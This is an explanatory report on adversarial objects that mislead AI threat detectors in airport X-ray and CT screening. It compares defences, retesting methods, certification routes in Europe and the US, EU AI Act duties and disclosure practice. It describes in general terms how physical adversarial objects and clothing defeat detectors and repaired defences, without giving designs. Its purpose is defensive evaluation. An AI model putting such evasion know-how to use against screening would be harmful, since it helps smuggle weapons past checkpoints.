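The type of attack used in training made a large difference to how well the detector resisted adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained one SSD detector on faint pixel changes and another on simulated adversarial objects, then tested both against adversarial objects. The table gives their average precision under attack for two kinds of knife.

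| SSD detector | Folding knives | Multi-tool knives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.11 | 13.37 |
| Trained on pixel attacks | 20.19 | 5.32 |
| Trained on object attacks | 55.82 | 57.82 |

For these knives, training on pixel attacks was no better than ordinary training. Training on object attacks raised the overall mAP under attack from 19.20 to 53.47, while the same repaired detector's clean score was 73.49. That closed about two thirds of the original gap. The score of 53.47 is also higher than the ordinary SSD's scores against objects designed for the other three detectors (26.90 to 45.60), so a mismatch between the objects and the retrained network is a less likely explanation for the improvement here.

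Clutter, rather than the adversarial design, might account for about half of the remaining 20 points, because a plain control object had lowered the ordinary SSD's score to 61.46. Liu and colleagues did not test the repaired detector with a control.

### The repairs on real scans

Liu and colleagues also tested both repairs on images from a commercial scanner. The overall scores under attack were lower than the clean scores by 39 points for augmentation and 32 for adversarial training. These are the results by type of item:

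| Under physical attack | DOAM, no repair | DOAM, attack-like shapes | Adversarial training on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 66.33 | 63.15 | 89.18 |
| Folding knives | 18.35 | 31.79 | 49.64 |
| Straight knives | 44.48 | 72.27 | 80.25 |
| Utility knives | 3.46 | 37.42 | 17.54 |
| All items (mAP) | 33.16 | 51.16 | 59.15 |

The last column probably refers to an SSD detector. There is no physical score for that detector before the repair, so it is unclear how much adversarial training improved it.

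Adversarial training has the better average but does worse on utility knives. An attacker who can choose the weapon will care about the detector's weakest category, where adversarial training scores 17.54 and augmentation, the simpler repair, scores 31.79. The baseline of 33.16 is the same as in the original physical test, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used the same scans. The objects in those scans came from an attack on an unrepaired DOAM, so the figures may overstate how well both repairs work.

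### A second program that looks for attacks

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and train a separate classifier to recognise attacked images. Its alarm is enough to stop the bag, so it doesn't have to find the knife. Liu and colleagues trained one on an older type of adversarial object and tested it on their own type. It classified only 57 to 77 per cent of the images correctly, but its AUC was between 96.5 and 98.9 out of 100.

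AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen clean one. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly at a fixed threshold. If every clean image scores 0.1 and every unfamiliar attack scores 0.3, the AUC is 100. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every image clean, and if half the images are attacked, its accuracy is 50 per cent.

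Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier fails to generalise. The high AUC supports a milder conclusion, that the classifier still ranked inputs well under the new attack but needed a different threshold. A developer could reset the threshold using some examples of the new attack, though the next attack might require another reset.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a method with an AUC of 98 can miss many attacks and raise many false alarms at a checkpoint. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean images catches about 72 per cent of attacks. On 10,000 harmless bags a day, it would raise up to 100 false alarms in addition to the detector's own.

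An attacker can also design an object to fool both the detector and the program meant to protect it. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried this on NAPGuard, a program that finds adversarial patches in photographs. An ordinary person detector's average precision against such patches was 47 with NAPGuard and 37 without it. Against one clothing pattern, average precision with NAPGuard was only 2.

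### Newer defences, tested with cameras

Liu and colleagues' three repairs appear to be the only published repairs tested against adversarial objects in X-ray images of bags. *CRaFT-XDet*, a recent X-ray detector, is trained with a term meant to make it robust to perturbations, but its published results include no test under attack. The better-tested newer defences protect cameras that detect people.

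In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine two kinds of image change during adversarial training. They place a patch at random on an object, divide the patch into small squares and keep the half of the squares that most affect the detector's error. They then add faint changes across the whole image so that the detector learns to resist more than patches. Zhang, Chang and colleagues instead add a filter in front of an adversarially trained detector. The filter measures how sharply brightness varies at several scales and blurs areas where the variation is unusually strong, as it often is in printed adversarial patterns.

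Both teams tested the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, with digital attacks designed against the defended version. Their results for undefended detectors are almost identical, so a rough comparison of average precision is reasonable:

| Defence | No attack | Printed patch | Clothing pattern 1 | Clothing pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on faint pixel changes | 96 | 56 | 31 | 40 |
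| PBCAT | 95 | 78 | 60 | 56 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 96 | 88 | 70 | 55 |

Training on faint pixel changes helped considerably here, although it did little for the X-ray detector. The training methods, networks and images all differed, so the cause is uncertain, and a result from either field may not hold in the other. The filter is especially doubtful for X-ray, because a bag is full of legitimate sharp edges and blurring them could also erase a knife. It also made the detector 2.5 times slower.

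*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection* (2026) builds the physics of infrared imaging into adversarial training and reports improvements with and without attacks. This approach might suit X-ray better. An X-ray version could use the attenuation law, but it would need its own tests on scanned objects.

The physical evidence for these camera defences is weaker than the digital evidence. Li and colleagues tested their repaired detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothes. They report that it found the people in most frames but give no score. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken in the physical world. The defence by Zhang, Chang and colleagues scored 100 on 192 video frames for each of two clothing patterns. But the clothes' designers had targeted an undefended detector, and adversarial training without the filter already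 scored 99 and 100, so the test was too easy to show whether the filter helped.

### New attacks against the repaired detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, showed how misleading it can be to test a repaired detector with old attacks. They printed adversarial patterns on clothes, filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles, and counted the frames in which a detector failed to find the person. Clothes designed for the undefended detector fooled it in 96 per cent of frames and fooled an adversarially trained version in only 5 per cent, but clothes designed for the adversarially trained version fooled it in 77 per cent.

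The researchers then designed one outfit to fool three versions of the detector at once. It succeeded in at least 65 per cent of frames against each of nine defences, seven of which they had not used in designing it. An attacker may therefore not need to know which repair a manufacturer has chosen.

These tests also weaken the argument that digital results are sufficient. A defence called Jedi ranked first of the nine against that outfit in the digital test but only fifth in the physical one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that its digital success depended on unrealistic rendering.

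A retest should begin with the old attack objects, because a repaired detector that still misses them has failed and needs no further testing. If the detector finds them, the developer uses full knowledge of the repair to design new objects that might evade it, then has them made and scanned. An independent laboratory without access to the software can apply the same kind of repair to its own surrogate detectors and design objects to evade several of them at once.

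A laboratory should test a repaired detector with more than one new attack method. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried three ways of defeating their filter when it protected an ordinary detector. Two left the detector's average precision at about 72, while the third, which kept the pattern's contrast too low for the filter to detect, reduced it to 59. The laboratory should report the lowest figure, as they did, after measuring the strongest attack again on fresh scans to remove the effect of luck.

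### Unfamiliar items and machines

A detector may have learned to resist only the combinations of item and attack it saw in training. To check this, the developer can leave one type of prohibited item out of the attacked training images and then test that type under attack. There is good reason to repeat this with several types, because results varied widely between knives in the 2023 physical test.

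The laboratory should also test on a scanner that supplied no attacked images for the repair. It needs clean scans from that machine too, because performance may fall there without any attack. *CRaFT-XDet* found 87.9 per cent of prohibited items in the dataset used to develop it, but 84.0 and 79.8 per cent in two unfamiliar datasets, with no adversarial objects in any of them. Different items and bags may explain some of the drop, but a tester who scanned only attacked bags could have attributed all of it to the attack.

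### When a repair makes ordinary detection worse

Most people who bring a prohibited item to a checkpoint have probably never heard of adversarial objects, so even a small loss in ordinary detection can outweigh a large gain under attack. For example, among bags with prohibited items, a repair might raise detection from 40 to 70 per cent for those that also contain an adversarial object but lower it from 95 to 94 per cent for the rest. If 10 of every 1,000 of these bags contain an adversarial object, the repaired detector catches three more of those 10 but misses about 10 more of the other 990. The repair reduces total misses only if more than about 1 in 30 of these bags contain an adversarial object.

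A simple count gives a forgotten penknife the same weight as a deliberately hidden weapon. The security authority may reasonably give the hidden weapon more weight, but it can do so only if the laboratory reports both changes.

Published results suggest that the loss of accuracy on clean images can be small. PBCAT lowered average precision on ordinary photographs from 96.2 to 95.4, and augmentation lowered DOAM's mAP on clean physical scans from 91.35 to 90.57. Losses of this size are hard to detect in a small test, so the laboratory should run the original and repaired detectors on the same stored scans and compare their results bag by bag.

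### What extra false alarms cost

Liu and colleagues did not report how their repairs affected false alarms on harmless bags. A repair that causes too many more false alarms could be unusable at a checkpoint. For example, if a checkpoint screens 10,000 harmless bags a day, a rise in the false alarm rate from 5 to 8 per cent would mean 800 false alarms a day instead of 500. If staff open every bag that triggers an alarm and each search takes three minutes, the 300 extra searches would add 15 hours of work a day.

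The benefit depends on how often people attempt an attack. If one bag in a million contains both a weapon and an adversarial object, this airport would screen one about every 100 days. Staff would carry out 30,000 extra searches in that time. If the repair improves detection of such bags by 30 percentage points, staff would carry out about 100,000 extra searches for each additional weapon found. Some authorities might accept that many searches to find a gun but not to find a small knife.

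A higher false alarm rate can also make a repair look better than it is, because lowering the alarm threshold would catch more attacked bags without any repair. A fair test compares the two versions at the same false alarm rate. In an invented example, the old version alarms on 50 per cent of attacked bags and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and the repaired version alarms on 70 per cent and 8 per cent. If the old version catches 66 per cent of attacked bags when its threshold is lowered to give 8 per cent false alarms, the repair accounts for only 4 of the 20 percentage points gained.

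### Safeguards outside the model

An alarm could provide some protection even when the detector recognises nothing. The European Commission already requires explosives detection equipment to raise an alarm when an item prevents detection, and APID software could do the same. It would flag any part of a bag that the scanner could not penetrate well enough for the software to find a knife. That would catch ordinary concealment behind dense objects, but not necessarily an adversarial object, which can be small and leave the knife visible in the scan.

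The Commission's rules also require explosives detection to work regardless of the material's shape, position or orientation. The public principle for APID software has no such requirement, though adding one could also help against attacks. In the 2023 physical test, small movements of the adversarial object greatly weakened the attack, so staff might expose some attacks by turning the bag, letting its contents shift and scanning it again. Nobody seems to have tested this on a current CT scanner.

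Random search works against any attack on the software, including attacks nobody has thought of, because the software does not affect which bags staff open. However, it covers few bags. If the airport used the 300 extra searches on randomly chosen bags instead of false alarms, it would open 3 per cent of all bags. A smuggler would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding a search on one trip and an 86 per cent chance over five trips. The repair in the earlier example, with its gain of 30 percentage points, would stop about ten times as many of the attacks it was built for as random search would, but it might not stop a new kind of attack.

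Human review can cover more bags than hand searches, because looking at an image is quicker than opening a bag. In a lane with alarm-only viewing, the system could send screeners a random sample of the images it has cleared. The sample has to be large to catch many of the missed weapons. Suppose a repaired detector still misses 30 of 100 attacked bags, and a screener would recognise the weapon in four out of five of those 30. Reviewing a random tenth of the cleared images would find 2 or 3 of the weapons, while reviewing every image would find 24.

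## Reporting, approval and checks in service

Even after a good retest, several decisions are needed before a repaired detector goes back into service. The developer decides whether the repair is finished, the security authority decides whether airports may use the new configuration, and each airport decides how to run its lanes under the authority's conditions. They may all use the same test report, but they need different information from it.

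### From a result to a decision

Suppose a laboratory tests a configuration against a pass mark of 85 per cent. The detector alarms on 78 of 100 bags that hold a knife and an adversarial object, and on 90 of the same bags with a control object instead. The configuration has failed. The authority could refuse approval, wait for a repair, or approve the configuration only for lanes where a screener views every image. If screeners recognised the knife in 80 per cent of the 22 missed bags, such a lane would catch about 96 of the 100. The laboratory measured the 78 but only assumed the 80 per cent, so its report should give the two figures separately.

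The report must also state when its result stops being valid. If the scanner runs version 4.3 and the report covers version 4.2, an airport manager should be able to tell from the report whether a new test is needed.

It makes sense to write two versions of the test report. The developer and the authority need the scans and the objects' designs and positions to reproduce the failure. An airport manager needs the outcome, the conditions and the measures to take. The designs would help the manager very little, and including them would create another copy that could leak.

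### The European route

ECAC launched its common evaluation in August 2009. *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment* (Peral Pecharromán, 2014) reports that national test centres had previously used different methods, which was complicated and costly for manufacturers and left authorities unsure how well deployed equipment performed.

A manufacturer starts by filling in a request form. On the version that ECAC (2023) published, the manufacturer must give all hardware and software versions, the trays used and the concept of operations, which is a document that sets out how staff use the machine. For APID software, the only option is Standard 1, with three concepts of operations that appear to match the explosives standards for cabin bags. Under C1, passengers take out liquids and large electronic items; under C2, they take out only liquids; under C3, they leave both in the bag.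 A laptop in the bag adds clutter, so an attack result from a C1 lane may not hold in a C3 lane.

The tests follow a common methodology, set out in a single document for each type of equipment. An ECAC task force writes the methodology and the organisation's directors general approve it. A management group assigns the equipment to a test centre in one of the contributing countries, which ECAC lists as France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The centre drafts a report, which the management group must endorse. If the configuration meets the standard, ECAC informs its member states and adds it to the public list.

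The list includes only equipment that passed. By October 2014, according to Peral Pecharromán, the centres had tested more than 180 configurations of liquid explosives detectors, of which 82 were on the list. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a result, but outsiders can't tell which ones failed or why.

Entries can also expand after they are first listed. In April 2026, ECAC listed the Smiths Detection product with one scanner variant, one algorithm version and three trays. By 28 July, the entry had two variants, two algorithm versions and six trays. The list marks the change endorsed in May as not affecting detection, but the July date has no such mark, so the public cannot tell how the second algorithm version qualified.

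A listing covers only the configuration that the centre tested, and it is not an approval. In the EU, approval is a marking called the EU Stamp. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) made the stamp a condition for installing several kinds of equipment after 1 October 2020, and the European Commission extended the condition to APID software in 2023. Equipment that has passed ECAC's evaluation is automatically eligible for the stamp. It first receives the status "EU Stamp pending", and airports may install and use it while they wait for the Commission's final approval.

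Other EU countries must then recognise the stamp. A country can depart from this by applying stricter measures or running its own approval scheme, but it must notify the Commission. In ECAC states outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, the national authority decides.

The TSA joined the process as an Associated Authority on 9 June 2025, after signing a memorandum of understanding. In ECAC's *CEP Management Group welcomes US Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the group welcomed the agency's expertise and the extra testing capacity it would bring. The announcement does not mention automatic acceptance of each other's approvals.

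That capacity is scarce. ECAC (2025) told manufacturers in October about work to address the shortage. In February 2026 the European Commission postponed by at least 12 months a deadline for upgrading the algorithms of explosive trace detectors, which analyse particles from surfaces, because laboratories had not finished the testing. A three-week physical attack test would compete for the same laboratories, so there is a practical reason to run part of it on stored scans.

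### The US route

In the United States, the TSA buys and operates most of the equipment, so it uses its tests to help decide what to buy. Under its 2019 guidebook, it combines detection results from the Transportation Security Laboratory, a government laboratory, with those from tests at its own facility and at airports. Its evaluators then judge the equipment's operational effectiveness, suitability and cyber resilience. A review board uses their judgement when considering whether to go ahead with the purchase.

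Adversarial objects are hard to place in this scheme because they lower the probability of detection, which counts towards effectiveness, by exploiting a flaw in software, which seems like a matter for the cyber resilience team. Each team could reasonably assume that the other had covered them, so a test plan should name the team responsible.

The evaluators can use data from outside laboratories under certain conditions, for example if they have approved the organisation and its test plan in advance and have validated the results. If a university team finds a weakness without prior approval and then reports it to the TSA, its data may not count in the formal evaluation, even if the finding is correct.

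The route is also slow. Moving from a detection standard to deployed technology took two to seven years for the standards that GAO reviewed. If a contract fixed the attack objects at the start, they could be years out of date by the time the first machine reached an airport.

The Transportation Security Laboratory is now helping the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security to validate machine-learning detectors. The US working paper that ICAO published describes a test strategy, still being developed, that would check whether an algorithm responds to the threat itself and whether its training data cover a wide range of scenarios, materials and types of passenger, but it gives no procedure for these checks.

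A tester can run the first check by changing the threat and its surroundings separately. Suppose most of a developer's training images of knives show them in the same model of hard case. The detector may have learned to alarm on the case rather than the knife. The tester can scan the case with and without the knife, then scan the knife in other bags. If the detector has learned to recognize the knife, it will alarm whenever the knife is present and will not alarm on the empty case.

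A detector could pass this check by responding only to the knife in ordinary bags, yet still miss the knife when someone adds an object designed to disturb the network. Failure would be more informative, because a detector that depends on the case will miss knives packed without it, and a smuggler can leave out the case without knowing anything about machine learning.

### What is public about attack testing

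ECAC's public form and APID lists mention no test with adversarial objects, and neither does the US working paper. Such tests may still take place, because many of the requirements are not public. The detailed requirements for the three APID standards are in a restricted decision, national authorities give classified requirements to manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis, and the US government classifies its detection standards. The 1993 protocol for explosives detectors allowed for deliberate countermeasures, so authorities have long known that a test may need to imitate an opponent.

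It is therefore plausible that some authorities test with adversarial objects, but an airport can't treat a public listing as evidence that a product has passed such a test. Someone with access to the restricted decision could ask whether the methodology includes objects designed to mislead a neural network, whether the laboratory designs new ones for each product, and whether it repeats the test after a software update. The second question matters most because developers can train against a fixed set of objects.

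The testing of AI in this field also appears unsettled more generally. Participants in ECAC's *First joint workshop on the impact of artificial intelligence techniques* chose the testing environment as one of four subjects for future work. In March 2026, the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* summarised an independent study of automated weapons detection, which found that AI performance and testing standards still needed clarity.

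### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, but most of them do not apply directly to aviation security equipment. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies only a few of its articles to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older laws, including the 2008 regulation on aviation security. It relies mainly on the people who write each sector's rules to add its requirements to those rules.

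For aviation security, the European Commission's *Article 102* adds a paragraph to Article 4(3) of the 2008 regulation. Anyone adopting detailed measures on technical specifications and "procedures for approval and use of security equipment concerning Artificial Intelligence systems" must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2. The Commission wrote the 2023 rules on APID software under Article 4(3), so the new duty would apply to a revision of those rules.

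The amending regulation states that Articles 102 to 110 of the Act apply from 27 July 2026. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026.

The duty falls on the rule-makers, who must take the requirements into account, which is weaker than having to comply with them. It does not oblige airports to test anything, and it leaves existing approvals in place. The timing is slightly odd, because the Commission already has to consider these requirements when it writes aviation security rules, but they will not bind high-risk AI in any product covered by the Act's list of product laws until 2 August 2028.

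One of those requirements is Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised people who try to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples or model evasion, defined in the article as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

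An adversarial object in a suitcase fits that description well, even though the attacker never touches a computer. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of resistance but sets no minimum and no test method. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include a physical test with control objects. The Commission might also conclude that the restricted standards already deal with the problem, in which case the public rules would not need to change.

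Article 15 also requires developers to declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This may be harder to carry over to security screening, because authorities restrict detection figures, which would help a smuggler. A sensible adaptation would give the figures only to authorities and approved users.

The amending regulation may also allow tests at working checkpoints. Under the new Article 60a, an EU country can let developers test high-risk AI in these products under real-world conditions, to check it against the Act's requirements, including Article 15. The country must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The article covers developers, so an independent laboratory would probably need to work with one. The test would also have to comply with the aviation security rules.

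### Software updates

The hardware and software on an EU airport's scanner must match the product's entry in a Commission database, so the airport cannot immediately install a repaired detector. The entry records the hardware version and detection algorithm and, where necessary, the system software, auxiliary hardware and concept of operations. An assessor can therefore begin an airport visit by comparing the version numbers on the machine with those in the entry.

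ECAC's form offers three routes for getting a configuration evaluated:

| Route | When a manufacturer uses it | What an attack test should add |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | A complete configuration | New physical scans with adversarial and control objects |
| Simulator re-test | A change to the detection software only | Stored attacked scans, then some new objects |
| Configuration change review | A change that the manufacturer believes does not affect detection | A check of whether the images reaching the detector have changed |

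The last column is a suggestion, not part of ECAC's procedure. The form does not define the simulator in a simulator re-test, but the name suggests that the laboratory runs the new software on stored scans. If so, adding an attack dataset would take little extra work.

Configuration change reviews need more care. If a manufacturer adjusts the scanner's image processing to make pictures slightly smoother, every ordinary knife may still set off an alarm while an adversarial object becomes more or less effective. Stored scans would not reveal this, so the laboratory would have to scan the physical objects again. ECAC's *Manufacturers and regulators discuss the future evolution of the CEP* (2026) reports that the organisation is introducing new procedures that include these reviews, so this is a good time for authorities to ask how the reviews treat deliberate attacks.

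### Wear, drift and periodic reviews

Performance can also change without an update. Sensors age, and passengers start to carry devices that were rare in the training images. GAO reported in 2019 that the TSA certified equipment before deployment but did not ensure that it still met detection requirements afterwards. Screeners regularly calibrated the equipment, but this showed only that it was minimally operational. When the Department of Homeland Security tested samples of deployed explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met the requirements.

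The gap between calibration and detection also exists in APID software, which that finding did not cover. A scanner can start up normally and produce a clear image while its detector runs with the wrong threshold.

The TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each technology after deployment. In December 2023 it added that further reviews should normally follow every two to three years. GAO closed its recommendation that the TSA develop a review process, but still lists its recommendation that the TSA carry out that process as partially addressed.

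Measuring detection in the field remains difficult because the TSA cannot use live explosives or simulants for these reviews, so it measures component performance instead. For checked-baggage CT systems, it used a national standard for image quality. GAO found notable progress but had concerns about the amount of test data and the lack of specific plans for body scanners and CT systems. In February 2026, the TSA replied that it had carried out an image quality test plan for body scanners and had a plan for measuring deterioration in CT systems. GAO was still waiting to assess the results.

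Image quality tests are good at detecting worn sensors, but they cannot detect a weakness that the neural network already had when it entered service. An airport could add two inexpensive checks for APID software. It could run a fixed set of stored scans through the installed software and compare the scores with those from the approved version. Any unexplained difference would point to a wrong version or setting. It could also send a sealed control bag through the lane each week to check the scanner and software together. EU rules already require routine testing of each piece of security equipment, and ECAC's *15th information session for security equipment manufacturers* (2024) reports discussions on a test piece for image quality.

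An airport cannot tell from daily alarm counts alone whether a software update has improved screening. If the share of bags that raise an alarm falls from 5 to 3 per cent after an update, the software may have become better at ignoring harmless objects, or it may have started to miss knives. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody sees the bags that raise no alarm, so the airport needs test bags with known contents to find out which has happened.

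### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone takes a prohibited item through a checkpoint while the screeners believe the person is an ordinary passenger. The test measures the whole checkpoint, including the scanner, the detector, the staff and their procedures. This is close to the TSA's definition of operational effectiveness, which concerns a system used by representative staff in its real environment.

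If the team also saves the software's output, it can tell which part of the checkpoint failed:

| Software's response | What the staff did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Nobody viewed the image | The detector |
| No alarm | A screener viewed the image and cleared the bag | The detector and the screener |
| Alarm | A screener cleared the bag from the image | The screener |
| Alarm | A colleague searched the bag and found nothing | The hand search |

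An alarm on a harmless charger in the same bag would make the last two rows harder to interpret, so the record should include the position of the alarm box.

Covert tests also tend to give imprecise rates. If 4 of 20 items get through, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. If 7 of 20 get through the following year, chance could easily explain the increase. A headline about a checkpoint's failure rate is therefore weak evidence that its software has worsened, particularly if the testers used different items or a different lane.

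A covert test with an adversarial object would show whether the attack still works at a real checkpoint, with a moving bag and hurried staff. However, the team would have to take a sensitive object into a public place, where they could lose it or a screener could photograph it. It makes sense to run such a test only after laboratory tests have shown that the object works, and to pair each run with a covert run using a control object.

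### Reporting a weakness

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported their findings to two security inspection companies and an airport checkpoint. This was sensible because the companies could strengthen their software and the airport could immediately make sure that inspectors kept looking at the images.

A team that finds a weakness in a product today should also notify the national security authority. The authority can find out where else the configuration is in use and alert other countries, while an airport can protect only its own lanes. The software developer and the scanner manufacturer may be different companies, as they are for SeeTrue's product. Both may need to know, since the repair could involve the detector, the image processing or both.

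The authority's legal options depend on what the restricted standard contains. The Commission can suspend an EU Stamp without notice if it receives information that equipment does not meet the standard for which it was approved. Airports may then install no more units and must operate existing ones with compensatory measures as appropriate, which could mean having a screener view every image. But if the standard does not require resistance to adversarial objects, a configuration could fail an attack test badly and still meet it. The Commission might then be unable to suspend the Stamp, and a country that wanted to act quickly would have to impose its own stricter measures.

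Testers should first tell the developer which configuration is affected and how serious the problem is, and ask for a secure way to send the full report. That report should include the objects' designs, the scans, the control results and the number of repeats, so that the developer can reproduce the failure. Airports that use the product need to know which extra checks to introduce and when, but they do not need the designs.

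Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days before they publish. That may be too short for airport detectors, because a repaired detector has to be evaluated again before airports can install it, and test capacity is limited. Publishing at a fixed deadline could reveal the weakness while every affected scanner still has it. But if researchers promise to stay silent indefinitely, the developer may have little reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to agree dates for the interim measures, the repair and the retest, and to let the authority decide on any extension.

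After that, the team can publish its test method, the number of objects and scans, the results with controls and the fact that a repair exists. It should leave out the product's name and the objects' shapes and positions while any airport still runs the old version. A laboratory working for the TSA may have less freedom, because the agency treats compiled results from tests with threat items as secret. The laboratory should settle what it may publish before it signs the contract.

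Liu and colleagues released their attack code when they could still count on human inspectors to make an attack difficult. If airports use a product with alarm-only viewing, a team that finds a weakness in it should withhold its attack code at least until those airports have installed the fix.
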